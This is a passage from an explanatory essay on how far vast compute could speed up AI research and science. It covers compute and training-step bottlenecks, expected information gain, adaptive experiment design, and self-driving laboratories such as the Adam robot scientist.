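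The second estimate is much weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no record of how much compute each company spent on research. They assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That ratio of experiments to training is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used, though the two sources may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the newer paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

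Under the second version, a reasoner that multiplies both its research compute and the size of its training runs by a thousand can run no more full-size experiments than before. It can run a thousand times as many only if it keeps its models the same size. Learning to predict the results of a full-size run from one a thousandth as big would have the same effect, and a superintelligent reasoner might be very good at that.

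Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more human researchers or compute. They calculate that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% and fourfold at 15%. They say the gain per point has been rising and could pass the threshold soon, but a shortage of compute for experiments could push it back down.

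Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If that process becomes a million times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. AI would then have to improve the other process for rapid progress to continue.

The latest evidence from inside an AI company shows no such slowdown yet. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and concluded that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. This doesn't show whether Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments.

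METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The public can't check METR's conclusion because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks before publication.

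### Why a training run can't finish at once

Even with unlimited chips, a reasoner would have to wait for each training run. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. At each step, the chips measure the model's errors on a batch of examples and adjust the parameters to reduce those errors. The next step measures the errors of the adjusted model, so it can't start until the previous step finishes.

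More chips can process a larger batch at each step, which gives a more reliable adjustment and reduces the number of steps. But the benefit runs out. OpenAI researchers proposed a rule of thumb for this in 2018:

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B₀/B)

B is the batch size, and B₀ is the batch size at which a run takes twice the minimum number of steps. If the minimum is 100,000 steps, a run with a batch size of B₀ takes 200,000. Using ten times as many chips, each doing the same work per step, cuts this to 110,000, and using a trillion times as many can't cut it below 100,000. If each step takes a second, the run lasts at least about 28 hours.

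The wait can be much longer when a model learns from its own attempts at long tasks. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs nearly three hours to write a million. If it has to finish a million-token attempt before each adjustment, 1,000 adjustments take almost four months. Developers can shorten this by starting new attempts before the previous adjustment is ready, though the model then learns partly from an older version's attempts. Faster chips would shorten every step, but a trillion more chips of the same speed would mostly let the reasoner run other experiments while it waited.

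## Choosing and running physical experiments

A reasoner with vast compute will still need physical experiments where simulations aren't good enough, but it can save laboratory time by choosing experiments well, so that it needs fewer of them. The mathematics of choosing well is fairly simple, but the calculations can be enormous.

### Expected information gain

Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂8, or 3 bits. Four of them predict that a perfect yes-or-no test will come out yes, and four predict no. Either result leaves four hypotheses and 2 bits of uncertainty, so the test provides 1 bit of information. Three perfect tests that each halve the remaining hypotheses are enough to find the right one.

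A test that checks only one hypothesis does worse. One time in eight, it confirms the hypothesis and the search ends. Otherwise seven hypotheses remain, with log₂7, or 2.81, bits of uncertainty. On average, 2.46 of the original 3 bits remain, so the expected gain is only 0.54 bits.

The expected information gain (EIG) is this average reduction in uncertainty. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give the general formula:

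EIG(ξ) = average of [log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ)]

Here ξ is the experiment's design, θ is a hypothesis and y is a result. The average covers every hypothesis, weighted by how likely it is, and every result it could produce. The first term measures how strongly the hypothesis predicted the result, and the second measures how strongly the reasoner expected that result before knowing which hypothesis was right. An experiment scores well if the hypotheses firmly predict different results. In the even split, the right hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1 and the reasoner gives it one half, so the gain is log₂2, or 1 bit.

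Choosing tests well matters more when there are more hypotheses. Checking eight hypotheses one at a time takes 4.4 tests on average, instead of 3 if each test rules out half of those remaining. For a million hypotheses, it takes about 500,000 instead of 20. More compute can't reduce the number below 20, since each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit on average, but a better instrument could. If it can distinguish 1,000 results, two measurements might be enough.

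Errors reduce the information a test yields. A test that splits the hypotheses evenly but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time yields 0.53 bits, about the same as the error-free test of a single hypothesis.

The plan with the fewest trials isn't always the cheapest. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) scores an experiment by the expected usefulness of its result, plus its weighted information gain, minus penalties for cost and risk. Suppose a test that splits the remaining hypotheses in half costs $1,000 and a test of a single hypothesis costs $10. Finding the right one among the eight hypotheses then costs $3,000 with three splitting tests, but only about $44 on average if they are checked one at a time.

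### Why the choice takes so much calculation

To score a design, a program picks a hypothesis at random and simulates a result. It then estimates how probable that result was across all the hypotheses, which takes a second set of random samples. It repeats this for many simulated results and averages them. With N results and M samples in the second set for each, the work grows as N × M.

Rainforth and colleagues note that this basic method's average squared error usually falls no faster than compute to the power −2/3. At that rate, making the estimate ten times more accurate takes 1,000 times the compute. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) describes a method that, under suitable conditions, needs only 100 times the compute for the same improvement. But *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still calls the exact calculation "often intractable".

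Scoring one design with 10,000 simulated results and 100 inner samples for each takes a million calculations, so comparing a million designs takes 10¹². If each calculation takes a million operations, the Frontier supercomputer could do them all in about a second. If each needs a simulation of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total is 10³⁰ FLOP, which would take Colossus 2 about 27 years. A thousand times the compute would cut that to ten days, so even the smallest of the three multiples could make the method practical.

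### Looking several experiments ahead

Most programs choose the experiment with the highest expected gain, update the probabilities, and repeat. This greedy approach ignores how one choice affects the next. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cutting a line in two places to make the pieces as equal as possible. A greedy program cuts first in the middle, so its second cut leaves pieces of a half, a quarter and a quarter. A program that planned both cuts would make them at one third and two thirds.

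Planning ahead properly means considering every design, every result it could have, every design that could follow, and so on. With 10 designs and 10 possible results at each step, the number of branches grows a hundredfold per step, so a plan for ten experiments has 10²⁰ branches. A millionfold increase in compute therefore lets the reasoner plan three more steps ahead, and a trillionfold increase lets it plan six more.

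Foster and colleagues avoid this tree by training a neural network on simulated experiments before the real ones begin. The network learns a policy, a rule that takes the results so far and returns the next design. In one test, the policy had to find two hidden sources from 30 measurements of a signal that faded with distance. It searched in a spiral until it detected a strong signal, then took several measurements nearby.

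The learned policy chose all 30 measurements in 0.05 seconds, while a conventional greedy method took 8,963 seconds, or about five minutes per choice. It also gained at least 20% more information. The greedy method did hardly better than a plan fixed in advance, perhaps because it had to approximate its updated probabilities at every step. In another test, on when to count infections during an epidemic, the policy gained only about 4% more information than a fixed schedule, so adaptive choices add little in some experiments.

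*Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) reports a policy that decides in 24 millionths of a second, fast enough to adjust an experiment while it runs. Training it required a supercomputer, and researchers must retrain it if their starting beliefs change much. *Active Inference with People* (2026) notes that such training may be difficult when the choice is between separate options with nothing halfway between them, such as two drugs.

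A bigger danger is that all the hypotheses are wrong. Three perfect yes-or-no tests of the kind above always leave one of the eight, even if the truth is a ninth that nobody thought of. The expected information gain doesn't reveal this error, because the program calculates it from the same eight. Rainforth and colleagues warn that a wrong model can cause serious failures, especially when each choice depends on earlier results. A careful reasoner would use some experiments to check predictions it already feels sure about.

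If each experiment takes a month, it hardly matters how quickly a policy chooses the next one. A reasoner could spend the whole month planning what to do after each likely result. It is worth using more compute to choose experiments that take longer to run.

### Adam and the yeast genes

Researchers began trying to automate this kind of choice well before today's AI models. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes Adam, a robot he helped build, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them physically.

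Adam studied yeast enzymes that biologists knew existed but couldn't match to a gene. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Adam used a logical model of yeast's chemistry, a database of genes and proteins, and searches for similar genes to guess which genes were responsible. It then grew yeast to test the guesses. *Representation of research hypotheses* says Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day. In 2009, its makers reported that it had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of the hypotheses.

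The clearest numbers on choosing experiments come from an earlier version of the robot, which the team described in 2004. It worked with yeast strains that each lacked a gene. Such a strain may not grow without an added chemical that it can no longer make, so the chemicals that restore its growth are clues to what the missing gene did. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for each possible experiment the program worked out what every remaining hypothesis predicted, then estimated the cost of the experiments needed to reach an answer. It ran the experiment with the lowest estimate.

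*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that letting the robot choose experiments cost a third as much as always running the cheapest one left. It cost a hundredth as much as choosing at random, though no biologist chooses experiments that way. Hayadan, a science news site, adds that the robot needed half as many experiments as the cheapest-first rule to reach 70% accuracy. The robot's performance was only competitive with that of people.

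### How many trials self-driving laboratories save

King says that a later robot, Eve, which searched for drugs, established the design of today's self-driving laboratories. In these laboratories, a program chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how many experiments this saves in chemistry and materials science. The median reduction was sixfold, with a range from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. Much of that range comes from differences in the baselines.

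| Goal | Baseline | Reduction in experiments | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal films that conduct well and need little heat to make | Random choice | 100 times | Replayed on a model fitted to real data |
| Tough mechanical structures | Even grid of 600 designs, each tested three times | 18 times | Physical |
| Tough mechanical structures | Same program without help from simulations | 10 times | Physical |
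| Best temperature for making a material | Human experts | 1.3 times | Simulated |

Only 7 of the 33 comparisons that Adesiji and colleagues list involved running both methods physically. The rest used old measurements or calculations. The seven physical comparisons had a median of 18, higher than the median for the whole set, so replayed data don't seem to be inflating the results. But only about 40% of the studies of self-driving laboratories measured performance against any baseline, and laboratories with disappointing savings may have been less likely to report them.

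In the best comparison with people, the program and 50 expert chemists tried to improve the yield of a reaction in which they could vary ten things. In the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the program's. By the fifteenth, the program was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments, it found the best conditions in the data set, which none of the chemists found. The program started behind because it had no built-in knowledge of chemistry, but it made better use of each result. A superintelligent reasoner would presumably also start with the chemists' knowledge.

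The advantage over random choice also fades in long projects. It tends to peak at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 experiments for four variables. After that, random sampling catches up because it has covered more of the possibilities. The program tends to save more experiments when there are more variables.

A project with four variables and a hundred experiments needs so little calculation that a trillion times more compute would hardly improve the choice of experiments. The project in the third row of the table is more relevant to a reasoner with vast compute. Its researchers first simulated how the structures would bend and break, which cut the number of physical tests needed by a factor of ten. Compute can replace experiments directly in this way if the simulation is roughly right.

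As with the search for formulas, people first had to choose what to vary and what to measure, and a program that cuts the number of experiments by nine-tenths is no help if they chose the wrong question.

Several systems from 2026 went further, but their results are harder to turn into a number of trials saved:

- PoLARIS, built by researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University, made nanomaterials in tiny flowing droplets. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, it ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and made the materials brighter. That is a measure of speed.
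- Polybot, at Argonne National Laboratory, worked with an "AI advisor" that alerts scientists when progress slows, so that they can change strategy. University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* reports that the resulting polymer performed 150% better than those made with the previous leading technique. That is a measure of quality.
- A system at Chalmers University of Technology combined about 60,000 known facts about yeast with laboratory measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* says the researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids for testing. Among other things, the tests found that a related compound partly protects yeast from formic acid.

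People still did some of the physical work at Chalmers. More generally, robots can run experiments around the clock, but graduate students have to repair them, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

### Ten rounds of one month

Suppose a biologist needs ten rounds of experiments. Each round takes four weeks, with three for growing and measuring cells and one for analysing the results and choosing the next experiment.

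| Change | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 40 weeks |
| Analysis and choice take no time | 10 | 3 | 30 weeks |
| Half as many rounds as well | 5 | 3 | 15 weeks |

Instant analysis saves a quarter of the time. Halving the number of rounds saves much more, but each round then has to achieve twice as much.

One way to do that is to run possible follow-up experiments before knowing which one is needed. Suppose each experiment has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. A laboratory could run the first experiment and all ten follow-ups together. Running ten rounds two at a time in this way would take 55 experiments instead of 10, but half the time. Running all ten rounds at once would take more than a billion experiments. The number of possibilities grows as it does in the planning tree, but here each one requires a physical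 experiment. Running a follow-up early is also impossible if it needs something that the earlier experiment produces, such as a new strain of yeast.

More compute doesn't directly shorten the three weeks. Yeast takes about an hour and a half to double under good conditions, so growing a thousand times as many cells takes about 15 hours, however well the reasoner understands them. A better instrument might need fewer cells, but it has to be built first. If halving the number of rounds depends on an instrument that takes 20 weeks to build, the first project takes 35 weeks, only five fewer than the original 40, and the next project to use the instrument takes 15 weeks.

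### Cheaper, faster and more parallel experiments

Month-long rounds of experiments may be a poor guide to how a superintelligent reasoner would work. It could run huge numbers of cheap experiments at once, learn from existing data, and favor experiments small enough to finish in minutes. Each of these methods can change the rate of discovery as well as save a few weeks, but they work much better in some fields than in others.

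A few parallel experiments can distinguish many hypotheses. In the example of eight hypotheses, the reasoner can number them from 000 to 111 in binary and use one test to find each digit of the correct one's number. The three tests don't depend on each other, so they can run in the same round. With a million hypotheses, 20 simultaneous tests are enough. This works if the reasoner can list the hypotheses in advance and devise a test for each digit. Yeast genetics comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since biologists can list the genes and a robot like Adam can test many strains side by side. Parallel testing works less well when the first result suggests a question that nobody had thought to ask.

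Existing data can also replace some experiments. The contest with the 50 chemists used reactions that had already been run, so the program could find the best conditions without new experiments. OpenAI recently had thousands of agents analyze an atlas of how disrupting genes affects cells in the mouse brain. Its researchers estimated that people would need months to a year for comparable work. The agents found new leads about brain disease. They shortened the analysis and probably improved the choice of experiments, but scientists still have to run further experiments to test the proposed mechanisms.

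Small, fast experiments provide the strongest support for the reply. PoLARIS took about six minutes per experiment, so ten rounds would take an hour instead of ten months. At this speed, the choice of method matters again, because the conventional method that Foster and colleagues tested would nearly double the time with five minutes of calculation before each experiment, while a learned policy would add almost nothing. The reply seems right for materials that a machine can make and measure in a droplet, but turning a bright nanomaterial into a working light detector would still take more development and testing.

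The reply is weakest in medicine. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an answer can cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Larger trials can reduce some of the delay. Suppose researchers need to see 100 heart attacks to judge a drug, and 1% of patients have one each year. A trial of 2,000 patients would take five years, while a trial of 20,000 would take six months. But the larger trial would show only the drug's effects during the first six months of treatment.
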